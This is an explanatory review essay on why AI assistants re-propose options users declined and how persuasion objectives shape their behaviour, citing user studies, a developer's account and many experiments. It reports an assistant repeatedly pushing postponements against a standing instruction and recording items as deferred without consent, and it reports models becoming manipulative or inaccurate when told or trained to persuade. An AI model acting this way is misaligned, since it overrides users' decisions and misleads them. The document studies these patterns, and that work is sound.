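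The patterns people missed often looked like good service. People took length for thoroughness and flattery for politeness, and those who mainly wanted an answer paid little attention to how it was phrased. Some trusted the model more than themselves. One participant found the praise for stopping medication heart-warming until she read the neutral reply and wondered, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" She noticed the problem only when she could compare the two replies. When an assistant renames an option that a user has declined, the user has to scroll back to the original offer to make that comparison.

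Even when participants recognised the manipulation, they preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of 310 cases. Only one of the 31 people who recognised the product recommendations as manipulative preferred that version, compared with about a third of those who recognised the flattery. Some people evidently enjoy compliments they don't believe, and it would be odd to insist that the flattery wronged them.

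Participants disagreed about whom to blame. For the fake counsellor, 22 named the company, eight the model and two the user. For the invented references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six people held the user responsible in the flattery scenario because they thought people shouldn't trust a chatbot blindly. One thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". Whom users blame may affect which problems companies hear about, since a user who blames herself for not reading carefully has little reason to complain.

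None of the scenarios included a refusal, so the study can't show how often people recognise an option they declined when it is offered again in new words. They probably miss more manipulation in daily use, where nobody asks them after every reply whether it was manipulative. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, where people were busy with tasks, most never flagged a manipulative turn. One interview participant planned to respond to the night lights by telling the assistant that she wasn't interested in buying anything at the moment. That would help only if the assistant applied her instruction to everything it might sell, whatever it called the product.

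### Compromises, corrections and real benefits

A smaller version of a declined offer may be a compromise the user welcomes. Suppose an assistant proposes reorganising a whole report, and the user says no because she has only an hour left. The assistant then offers to swap two sections, which takes five minutes, and she is delighted. Reminding her that the swap was part of the plan she rejected wouldn't change her mind, because her objection was about time.

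The door-in-the-face technique also produces willing agreement, so her pleasure doesn't settle every case. If the groups in Cologne were otherwise alike, about a quarter of the people who said yes after refusing the large request would have refused the smaller request if it had come first. Neither the researchers nor the people themselves could tell who was in that quarter. The same would be true of customers who take the monthly plan.

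It seems too strict to forbid smaller offers for that reason, since most people who accept them would have wanted them anyway. But an operator shouldn't open with a plan it expects people to refuse just so that the next one looks generous. Like a discount, the smaller offer should also answer the user's objection. An assistant that comes down from a year to a month and then to a week is nagging the user with a series of discounts.

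Corrections are easier to judge when the user has given a reason for declining. Suppose a woman declines a backup because she doesn't want her files on the internet, but the backup would stay on her laptop. The assistant should tell her that the backup she turned down doesn't upload anything, and she may well accept it. If the assistant instead offers to "take a local snapshot", it indicates that the copy is local but conceals that this is the backup she declined. She can't tell that she is reconsidering an earlier decision, so she may not recall any other objections she had.

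The assistant also needs some sign that the woman has misunderstood. If she had written only "no backup", the assistant would have had no mistaken belief to correct. Anyone with a proposal may be tempted to assume that people who refuse it haven't understood it, and a company could easily train an assistant to assume the same.

New wording can also reveal a benefit the user hadn't considered. An older man rejects strength training because he pictures a gym full of young people. Later he mentions that he struggles to get out of his armchair, and the assistant describes an exercise he can do with a kitchen chair that would make standing up easier. If the assistant then tells him that this is strength training, he might laugh and do it anyway, because he now knows that it doesn't require a gym and would help with something he cares about.

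Other rewordings give the user no new information but may still make an option more attractive. A plan that costs $9 a month costs about 30 cents a day, and some people who refuse the first price will accept the second. If they would lose interest once told that the two prices are the same, the assistant has reframed the offer. Some might still want the plan and sincerely explain that they had never thought of the cost as so small. The test would then allow the offer, although a critic could reasonably object that the daily price has merely made the cost harder to feel.

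An assistant that applies the test silently also has to predict how the user would react, and one trained to sell will tend to predict that she would see a good reason to reconsider. It can instead tell her, "This is the plan you turned down, at the same price," and let her decide whether 30 cents a day is such a reason.

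## Why assistants return to rejected proposals in task work

A company may earn something when its sales assistant describes a refused plan more attractively. Assistants also bring back rejected proposals when people are writing software, editing documents or planning projects, and often no one seems to benefit. The user has to refuse again, and the company pays for the extra computing. Assistants probably do this because of how language models use earlier text and what their training rewards. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation, but mostly in settings where no user rejects a proposal.

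### Six weeks of postponed fixes

The most direct evidence is a software developer's 2026 account in Radar, a site run by the technology publisher O'Reilly. The developer was working on free software that helps AI find bugs, and used Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant, to plan the work, send instructions to a second agent and check the results. There was no deadline, and the developer had told Cowork that every outstanding fix would go into the current release.

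Cowork nevertheless proposed releasing what was ready and moving the remaining fixes to the next version, although the developer hadn't planned one. The developer refused. Cowork made the same proposal a few minutes later, and then a third time. Over the following weeks, it raised the idea again every few days in different words. The developer eventually had Cowork search about six weeks of chat history for every time it had pressed for a postponement against the instruction. It found more than a dozen, including five where the rule was visible in the conversation.

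In one exchange, a readiness check found four new problems, and Cowork's report listed some of them under "Acceptable to defer to v1.5.7", the version after the one in progress. In the same message, Cowork accurately restated the developer's instruction to fix everything now, so it had not lost the refusal, as can happen when software drops older messages.

Cowork also began calling postponed work "carry-forward". When the developer asked what that meant, it replied that it had been inventing "a phantom future release" to put the work in. Within a day it had postponed 11 of the 15 problems from a code review. The next morning it proposed a release with seven known bugs listed for later. It cited the rule against postponement to justify this, apparently on the grounds that listing the bugs was better than postponing them silently. Another time, it offered to postpone two items unless the developer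 wanted them fixed now, then recorded both as postponed in the same reply. That is worse than asking again, because the developer had no chance to refuse.

The second agent, which ran in Claude Code with separate memory, did something similar. It listed postponement as one of three options and noted in the same message that the rule allowed only the other two. This makes a single overloaded conversation a less likely cause. But the two agents weren't fully independent, because both were Claude products that could share a tendency from training, and Cowork wrote the second agent's instructions.

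### A rule that lets the work end

The developer asked Cowork and several other chats to examine their own behavior, and settled on the name "continuation pressure" for a tendency to end every reply with another action for the user to approve. When these chats offered a choice, every option was something for the assistant to do, and none was to wait.

The name doesn't fit the postponements very well. Moving a bug to a later release lets the current release finish sooner, which looks more like a push to stop than to continue. Wendi Soto, a cybersecurity researcher who read a draft, suggested describing the model differently: "It will close every loop it can find except the conversation itself." Her description fits more of the examples, because postponing a bug closes it on paper. But both describe the behaviour from outside, as the developer acknowledges, and neither explains its cause.

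The developer first required scripts that perform destructive operations to include a safety pause, but this did not change the wider pattern. The developer then banned replies that ended with "want me to" and an offer. That ban lasted less than a day, because the "carry-forward" episode had already shown that the model could drop a phrase and keep the behaviour. The developer replaced it with a rule in a file of standing instructions. Under it, the assistant should treat "done" as the normal state after finishing a piece of work, and should not propose the next action, announce future work on its own authority or leave a task waiting for the user's signal.

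The original pattern didn't return over hundreds of further turns. The developer is cautious about this result because a related investigation had already found the pressure in places the rule didn't mention. The developer had also become so quick to spot the pattern that some of the improvement may have come from avoiding situations that led to it. The rule also combines two changes, since it makes stopping acceptable and forbids announcing a future version, with a version number as the example. The developer had forbidden postponement many times before without success, which suggests that permission to stop made the difference. But the earlier prohibitions appeared in the chat and this one in a permanent file, which could also explain why it worked.

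The main pattern also comes from only one person's projects. The model whose behaviour was in question compiled the log by searching for examples of something its user had already described to it, so the log may include doubtful cases and miss real ones. Nobody counted how often the assistant could have proposed a postponement but didn't. The developer had the model separate what it could check in the transcript from guesses about why it happened, because in 2023 research, models had explained their answers fluently without mentioning what had actually swayed them. That is a sensible precaution, but a correct description of a transcript doesn't establish a cause.

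The account shows that an assistant can correctly restate a refusal and still propose the refused thing in the same message, so a good explanation of why assistants return to rejected proposals has to allow for this.

### Rejected ideas that affect the answer

One possible reason is that a model treats everything in the conversation as part of the task, including rejected ideas. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Intent-Eval, a benchmark of 414 tasks in arithmetic, programming, database queries and the use of software tools.

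In the researchers' worked example, a user asks how much a chef spent on onions and gives the details over several messages. The chef bought four bags, each bag weighs 50 pounds, and a pound costs $1.50, so the answer is 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300. The researchers ran each task in four versions that differ only in what happens after the user mentions the number of bags.

| What the user does next | Bags that count | Correct answer | Mean accuracy on all tasks, eight models |
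|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on with the details | 4 | $300 | 55.43% |
| Asks two neutral questions about the number of bags | 4 | $300 | 51.00% |
| Suggests two bags, then accepts the change | 2 | $150 | 49.88% |
| Suggests two bags, then rejects the change | 4 | $300 | 47.37% |

A rejected change lowered accuracy by 8.06 percentage points compared with no interruption. Part of that drop comes from the extra messages, since two neutral questions, which add the same number of user messages without proposing anything, lowered accuracy by 4.43 points. That leaves 3.63 points for the rejected change itself. Both effects are small compared with the drop from spreading a task over several messages. When the user gave all the details at once, the models averaged 91.73%.

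The additional drop in performance after a rejection also varied by subject. On the programming tasks, the eight models averaged 74.8% without interruption, 62.8% after the neutral questions and 65.0% after a rejected change. So in the field closest to the O'Reilly developer's work, rejecting a change lowered the average no more than asking neutral questions about the task. However, the programming changes only renamed a function, which is much simpler than deciding what goes into a release.

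To see whether rejected ideas had got into the answers, the researchers examined 748 cases, across ten models, in which a model answered correctly without interruption but wrongly after the user rejected an idea. About 60% of the wrong replies contained the rejected content. In one case, a user says Jairus earns $0.80 a task and Jenny $0.50, and that each completes 20 tasks. The user suggests raising Jairus's pay to $0.90, then rejects the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and reported a difference in earnings of $8 instead of $6. The 60% figure may somewhat overstate how often models made this mistake, because the automatic check also counted explanations, where a reply could mention a rejected number only to dismiss it.

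Repeated rejections lowered accuracy more. In a further test with four models, accuracy fell by 20.77 points after the user had proposed and rejected four different changes, compared with 8.13 points after four rounds of neutral questions. A user who thinks aloud and discards several ideas may therefore get worse answers than one who never mentions them.

In all these tasks, though, the user rejected her own proposal. The assistant had not suggested two bags, and the benchmark doesn't record whether it suggests them later. Intent-Eval therefore tests one way an assistant might miss a refusal, but it doesn't measure nagging. Missing a refusal in this way could explain why a rejected item reappears in a plan or a draft. It explains Cowork's readiness report less well, because that report correctly stated which instruction was in force.

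The researchers also tried to remove the confusion through training, using a method called Intent-OPSD that pairs two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, receives the whole task in a single message that contains only the requirements still in force. For example, that message specifies four bags if the user rejected the change to two, and two bags if she accepted it. The other copy, the student, receives the full conversation, including the rejected or replaced parts, and writes an answer. At each step of that answer, the training compares the two copies' probabilities for what comes next and adjusts the student's towards the teacher's.

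The method helps models follow long conversations, but they still often make mistakes after a user rejects a change. Averaged over four relatively small models, accuracy rose from 40.31% to 51.12%. After a rejected change, the gain was smaller, from 31.46% to 38.57%, slightly below the 39.13% that the models reached with ordinary training on the teacher's correct answers. On arithmetic after a rejected change, the method made one of the four models considerably worse.

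### Why the same suggestion comes up again

An assistant can also return to its own rejected proposal because the text stays in the conversation, and language models tend to repeat text that is already there. Gumaan (2026) measured how strong this tendency is when an agent's action has just failed, in *Feedback That Backfires*.

When an agent sends a badly formed call to a tool such as a calendar, the software usually adds the failed call and an error message to the record and asks the model to continue. Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In each case, he compared how likely the model was to write the faulty call before it was tried and after the record showed it had failed. Among four candidate actions, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

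He then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't mention success or failure. The presence of the call in the record alone accounted for 83% of the increase, so a clearer error message would have done little. An instruction not to repeat failed calls left the probability almost unchanged, but replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

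Deleting the failed attempt was the worst remedy. When one of the models worked through 24 tasks by itself, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. With each failure deleted from the record, the share rose to 80%. The model was set to choose the most probable text every time, so the same record produced the same mistake. If a chat product shortens a long conversation by removing both a proposal and the user's refusal, it recreates the situation in which the assistant made the proposal, and the assistant is likely to make it again.

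A failed tool call isn't a refusal by a person, and the models were far smaller than those behind popular assistants. The effect was weaker in the larger models of the same family. Gumaan fitted a line on which the effect would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but he advises against relying on an extrapolation so far beyond his data.

In *Visible but Not Avoided*, Chen, Chen and Vong (2026) studied something closer to an assistant's own rejected proposals, and used larger models. They asked three openly available models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, to improve an agent that operates a phone. In each of 30 rounds, a model chose one change from a menu of 40. The software tested the change, kept it if accuracy rose by more than two percentage points, and otherwise showed it in the history as not kept.

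When given a history made up mostly of randomly chosen rejected changes, the models proposed one of them again in only 5 of 180 cases. In their own runs, where they had picked the rejected changes themselves, they did so in 329 of 924 cases. Mistral Small accounted for most of these, with a rate of 66%. The other two models had rates just under 20%, about the same as picking from the menu at random.

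A model has little reason to return to a random item, but it chose its own proposals because they suited the task, and the task hasn't changed. When the researchers removed the entire history, all three models still favoured the changes they had picked before. An assistant that suggests a backup whenever a folder is about to be deleted will have the same reasons to suggest one after a refusal, and will do so unless the refusal outweighs them.

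In a set of saved situations, models repeated a rejected change in 30% of cases. A reminder listing the changes already in use or rejected cut this to 9%. Adding an instruction not to propose them brought it to 3%, though that further drop may have been chance. Listing the same items without their status had little effect. These results are more encouraging than Gumaan's with small models, but harder to reconcile with the O'Reilly account, in which repeated reminders failed. The reminder here may have worked better because it named exact items from a menu, whereas "postpone nothing" is a general rule that the assistant had to apply to each new problem. Changes in this experiment were rejected on the basis of a test score, not by a person, so it can't show how models weigh a user's wishes against their own assessment.

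Products that keep notes between sessions can make this problem worse by recording a proposal as if the user had agreed to it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers to turn down all future sales pitches without asking. The user moves on without answering, so when a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should check with her before declining it. The researchers replayed months of such conversations to two personal agents, each running on two different models. When the agents kept an ignored proposal in their notes, they recorded it as a confirmed fact or decision 86% to 100% of the time. The tests included proposals that users accepted, ignored or changed, but none that they refused outright. Even so, once a note presents a suggestion as the user's own wish, the assistant cannot tell in a later session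 that she never wanted it.

### When doing nothing is the right answer

Assistants may also keep proposing things because their training rarely rewards them for making no change. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 200 reports of bugs that programmers had already fixed, so the right response was to leave the program unchanged. The five models tested made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

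Telling the agents to check first whether the bug still occurred was not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in about 65% of cases with or without that instruction, and GPT-5.4 mini got worse, falling from 60.5% to 47.5%. When the instruction added that they could leave the code unchanged if there was nothing to fix, Sonnet did so in 80.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 88.5%. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made almost no difference. The developer in the O'Reilly account cites this study, because the "done" rule also presents stopping as a success.

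Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Knowing When to Stop*. They gave coding agents repair tasks that the agents could not finish without outside help because of an obstacle in the environment. Of the runs that needed help, 34.0% used up their whole budget instead of stopping. That share fell to 6.7% when the agents had a tool for asking for help.

Neither experiment includes a refusal. The users in the bug-report study had asked for a fix, so the agents that changed working code were following the request too literally. A habit of editing code would also have led Cowork to fix the bugs at once, as the developer wanted. The experiments support the narrower idea that agents treat a reply without new work as a failure unless told otherwise. It is plausible, though nobody has tested it directly, that such an agent returns to a rejected proposal because it needs something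 to offer after the refusal and that proposal is already available.

Permission to stop can also lead agents to leave necessary work undone. Gloaguen and colleagues also gave the agents bugs that had been only partly or incorrectly fixed. With the bug report alone, Sonnet wrongly left 70.7% of them untouched, and with permission to do nothing it left 81.3%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. An assistant with a strict "done" rule might likewise delete a folder without mentioning that it holds the only copy of somebody's tax records.

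### Tests in which the user says no

At least one controlled experiment has a user decline the assistant's own proposal, though not in task work. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user tell 17 chatbots about suicidal thoughts. All of them recommended outside help, such as a crisis line. The user declined up to ten times, then sent ten messages about medieval history. Each chatbot had 150 of these conversations.

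Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. In 53.6% of conversations, the chatbot repeated the recommendation after the user had changed the subject, and rates for individual chatbots ranged from 1.3% to 99.3%. In all five comparisons between two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

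These differences in response to the same scripted refusals show that language models don't inevitably return to rejected proposals. Claude models dropped the referral almost at once, but Claude products kept proposing to postpone bug fixes. The versions may have differed, but the contrast suggests that a model's response to refusal depends heavily on the kind of proposal.

The experiment can't measure nagging, because repeating an offer of help may be right when someone's life is at risk. Nepal and colleagues think dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify. They also found that only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what stood in the way of seeking it, so the persistent chatbots were mostly repeating themselves. The study also has no comparison group in which the user mentions suicidal thoughts but doesn't refuse help. When a chatbot brings up a crisis line during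 a conversation about castles, it may be responding to the original disclosure, and the refusal may have made no difference.

Research on recommendations offers some evidence that models can accept a rejection. *TRACE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 10,000 artificial conversations about restaurants, hotels and attractions. In many of them, a traveller rejects a suggestion and adds a new requirement. A language model without special tools made a correct recommendation after the rejection in 98.8% of cases. Its first choice was right only 53.3% of the time overall, so either the new requirement made the choice much easier or the measure of recovery was more lenient. The test also looks only at the next recommendation, whereas the O'Reilly developer's trouble lasted for weeks. By contrast, *USB-Rec* (2025) describes a small Llama model that kept recommending the same films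 despite the user's feedback, but that is a single example.

No published experiment appears to have an assistant make its own proposal during an ordinary task, then compare conversations in which the user declines it with matched conversations in which the user doesn't. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how often assistants return to rejected proposals in everyday work, or whether a refusal makes them less likely to raise the proposal again.

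### How to measure unwarranted re-proposals

Such a test could start by giving an assistant an ordinary task and waiting for it to propose something the user didn't ask for. The assistant has to come up with the proposal itself. *Visible but Not Avoided* found that models easily avoid rejected options they had no reason to favour, so a proposal written by the researchers would make most assistants look better than they are.

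The software then saves the conversation and continues it in two versions. In one, the user writes, "No backup, please. Now rename the other files by date." In the other, she writes only the second sentence. Her later messages are the same in both versions and have nothing to do with backups.

The main result is the share of declined conversations in which the assistant makes at least one unwarranted re-proposal within its next k replies, where k is a number that the researcher fixes in advance:

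D(k) = declined conversations with an unwarranted re-proposal within k replies ÷ all declined conversations

The same calculation for the matched conversations gives C(k), the rate at which the assistant returns to the idea when nobody has refused it. The difference, C(k) − D(k), is how much the refusal lowered that rate.

People or models then have to judge the replies. They should count replies that offer the same option under a new name or in a smaller form, and leave out cases where the assistant has discovered something that makes it fair to ask again. To help them apply the same rules to both versions of the conversation, it would be best to show them only the original proposal and what followed the user's answer, not the answer itself.

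Here is how the results might look for three imaginary assistants, with 400 matched pairs each and k set to ten. All the numbers are invented.

| Assistant | Returned to the idea after a decline, D(10) | Returned to it without a decline, C(10) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 400 (18%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 22 points |
| B | 24 of 400 (6%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | −1 point |
| C | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | −15 points |

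Refusing cuts Assistant A's repetitions by more than half, but almost one user in five still has to refuse twice. B would bother people least because it rarely returns to anything, but a gap of one point could easily be chance, so we can't tell from the test whether B responds to refusals at all. With C, refusing doubles the chance of hearing the proposal again, possibly because naming the backup in order to refuse it makes the model more likely to write about backups. The first column of results shows that A and C both repeat themselves too often, but not that refusing reduces the repetition with A and increases it with C.

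The measured rate also depends on k. Suppose A returned to the idea in 16 of its 400 declined conversations in the next reply, in 36 by the third and in 72 by the tenth. A researcher who checked only the next reply would report 4% instead of 18%. The researcher should therefore publish the rate for several values of k. They should also publish the number of repetitions in each conversation, because D(k) counts a conversation once whether the user has to refuse one more time or five.

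An assistant that kept quiet about the tax records would also score well on D(k), as it would on any simple count of repetitions, so each conversation needs a third version with a relevant new fact.

Real conversations could supply naturally worded refusals, but few contain any. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* reports a count from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In 1,796 English conversations with at least three user messages, the researchers found 395 places where the assistant proposed how it would proceed. Users rejected 14 of these proposals (3.5%) and ignored another 96. At that rate, collecting 400 real refusals would take about 51,000 such conversations, though an estimate based on 14 cases is rough. The scarcity of refusals may also help explain why general benchmarks have missed the problem.

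Running every conversation both with and without an operator's instruction to promote the proposal would also show how much repetition that instruction adds.

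## Assistants told or trained to persuade

A persuasion objective is an instruction or training signal that makes an assistant's success depend on whether the user changes belief or behaviour. One kind is an operator's instruction to promote something. The company behind the budgeting assistant might write in the system prompt, "Your goal is to move free users to the paid plan." A political campaign might tell a chatbot to win support for a policy. Such an instruction doesn't change the model itself, and deleting it removes the goal.

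A developer can also train an assistant to persuade. The developer collects conversations, records which ones changed the user's mind or led to a donation or purchase, and trains the model to write more replies like the ones that worked. Or the developer trains a second model to predict which of several draft replies is most likely to succeed, and the software sends that one. A goal built in either way won't appear in the system prompt.

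In neither case does anyone have to write "ignore refusals". What the assistant does after a refusal depends partly on what the score counts.

### Why counting acceptances favours asking again

Suppose a user has declined the paid plan, and each further request from the assistant has a 5% chance of succeeding, regardless of what happened before. The chance that five requests all fail is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23%.

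If the company scores the assistant 1 for an acceptance and nothing for annoyance, every further request adds 0.05 to the expected score. The hundredth request is worth as much as the first, so it always pays to ask again. Now suppose the company also subtracts 0.1 for each unwelcome request. The assistant gains 1 point 5% of the time and loses 0.1 the other 95%:

0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045

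Each request now lowers the expected score, so a system that maximises the score stops. It would still make a first offer if that were more likely to be accepted. If 20% of people accept the plan when they first hear about it, the first offer is worth 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12. Any penalty above about 0.053 is enough to make later requests lower the expected score, but a company that doesn't consider annoyance has in effect set the penalty at zero.

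Several of these assumptions are unrealistic. The requests wouldn't be independent, because people who are easy to persuade tend to accept early, leaving those who are harder to persuade. If the chance halves each time, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, five requests succeed in only about 9% of cases. Without a penalty, though, even the fifth request adds an average of 0.003 points, so falling odds alone don't make the system stop. Annoyance also builds up, so the fifth request probably does more harm than the second. Some customers leave for good, and others accept and then cancel.

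Companies can easily count acceptances, but they often can't see annoyance, since many irritated users just carry on with what they were doing. Refusals are easier to see, so a company could give no credit for an acceptance that follows one, unless the user brought the subject up again or something relevant had changed. That would remove the reward for asking again, but discouraging it would take a penalty.

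Training also can't reward repetition that never occurs in the training conversations. If each conversation ends with the model's first answer, training neither rewards nor penalizes what the model does next.

### Training for changed minds and sales

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models, covering 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

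Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by an average of 8.34 points. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60 points, 27% more. Some techniques that campaigners rate highly, such as drawing out a person's own views before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

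The researchers also tried two kinds of training. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not reliably change how persuasive they were. The second kind trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would shift. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.32 points for openly available models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model from 2024. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

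More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved opinions by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

Persuasion was correlated with the number of claims, whether true or false. The falsehoods themselves apparently didn't help, since one model became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. Scoring a model on whether it changes minds doesn't penalize false claims.

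Like the first version of the budgeting example, the reward model had no penalty for annoying the user, yet training mostly made the assistant give more facts. That may be because a discussion of housing policy doesn't end with a button for the user to press. A persuasion objective therefore doesn't always lead to nagging. Training strengthens whatever raises the score in the conversations it covers, and in these conversations, giving a lot of information raised it.

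In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches. A model wrote two pitches for each product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the training made the model more likely to write pitches like the winner. In one version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. When people compared pitches from a model trained this way with pitches from the original model, they preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

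Misleading pitches also became more common but stayed rare. Their share rose from 2.28% to 2.60% for the model that people judged, and from 0.91% to as much as 1.43% for the other. El and Zou report these as increases of 14% and 57%, which is correct but makes small changes sound large. More importantly, the misleading claims increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

### Selling books and raising money

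In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly picked a fifth of the books to treat as sponsored, and the researchers varied how it promoted them.

| How the software promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% |
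| Chat assistant that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat assistant with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

About 20% would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference, so most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. Five models from different companies produced similar results.

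The assistants praised almost every sponsored book, but praise didn't predict whether people chose one. People more often chose a sponsored book when the assistant attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so they may not have caused the choices. If they did, someone who watches for enthusiastic promotion will miss much of the steering, because it happens in how the assistant describes the other books.

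The label result gives little reason to hope that disclosure will prevent hidden influence, since the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be chance. A "Sponsored" label identifies the favoured book but doesn't reveal that the assistant has played down the competing books.

Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 61% and 70% of each group took the dollar, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion produced real conviction, since people kept promoted books as readily as other books. But since most people preferred a dollar to the book, it is hard to know how the result would carry over to a $9 monthly plan. Once participants learned which books the software had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive assistant and hardly changed in the search group.

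Companies now have a commercial reason to make assistants steer users in this way. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) notes that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, though an advertisement next to an answer doesn't mean that the model has instructions to favour the advertiser. The paper also describes earlier tests in which, when the operator gently encouraged them to, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

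Users can counter such a nudge if they know what to ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short requests a customer could add, and the most effective cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models. In two OpenAI models, it cut them to zero. This suggests that a model can stop steering despite the operator's instruction, at least when the user asks for a different kind of answer before the recommendation appears.

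*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared charity appeals by Claude Opus 4.6 with those by 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than a control group, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either.

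Claude had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. In the same project's experiments on political opinions, AI models lost their lead over trained debaters when the researchers limited the models to short replies at human speed. The lead seems to have come from how much the models could write, and there is no sign that they won by wearing people down.

### When the caller keeps calling

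Debt collection provides better evidence on persistence because the calls continue after the first refusal. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that used both human and AI callers. The AI callers understood speech but answered from scripts, so they were much more limited than today's chat assistants.

When a borrower said he couldn't pay, the AI caller warned him about late fees, damage to his credit record and more phone calls. It might also mention possibly telling his parents or colleagues. A borrower who asked for more time could have until the end of the day. If he shouted or complained about the calls, the software couldn't categorize his answer, so it ended the conversation. But if he still owed money, the AI kept phoning him, almost twice a day for up to 360 days.

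The AI caller recovered less than human callers did. On small debts that stayed with the AI, it had collected nine percentage points less of the overdue amount after about a month and five points less after a year. The lender also ran a randomised experiment with larger debts, in which AI called half the borrowers for the first few days before humans took over. A year later, those borrowers had still repaid slightly less than the other half. They were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

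The human callers pestered people too. In the first 25 days they phoned borrowers with small debts two to four times as often as the AI did, so this result doesn't prove that pestering backfires. Choi and colleagues think the AI's persistence after the first month may have helped it catch up. They suspect it did worse because people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. Fewer borrowers made promises to the AI, and those who did were less likely to keep them.

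A debt also differs from a subscription offer because the borrower owes the money and can't settle the matter by declining. Still, the study shows that the cost of an unwelcome approach can appear months later, in payments the caller never mentioned. A company that scored its callers only on the first debt would miss that cost.

### Guilt, fear and resistance

If pushy messages put people off, an assistant trained to succeed might learn to avoid them. A Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), offers some support for this. Its 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India each considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side.

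The model had a hidden goal in both versions of the experiment. Its instructions were to use manipulative tactics in one version and not to deceive in the other. Neither version counted as what Akbulut and colleagues call rational persuasion, which requires an open goal.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal of persuading. The goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation, most often appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt.

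On policy and investments, both versions changed more minds than the cards did. The two versions did about equally well in most comparisons, but the instructions to manipulate helped in two cases, strengthening people's existing views about investments and reversing their preferences about supplements. On supplements, the version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

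Some tactics, such as attacking an opposing group, were associated with more change in belief and behaviour, but appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less. That is the opposite of what a company would hope for from confirmshaming, and it is consistent with the anger that manipulative farewells provoked in users of companion chatbots. But the timing of these tactics was left to the model, which may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. An experiment would have to assign guilt at random to establish that it backfires.

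Even if pressure does backfire, training an assistant on a score for successful persuasion protects users only from tactics that fail. The training would remove a clumsy guilt trip but keep the quiet underselling that seems to have worked in the book experiment, or a farewell that makes people curious enough to stay.

### Whether models try when told to

A company that gives an assistant the goal of persuading users needs the model to comply. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests whether models do so with the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. One language model is instructed to persuade a user of a statement, a second plays the user and begins by objecting, and a third judges whether each of the first model's replies tries to persuade. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions to encouragement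 of terrorism and other serious crimes.

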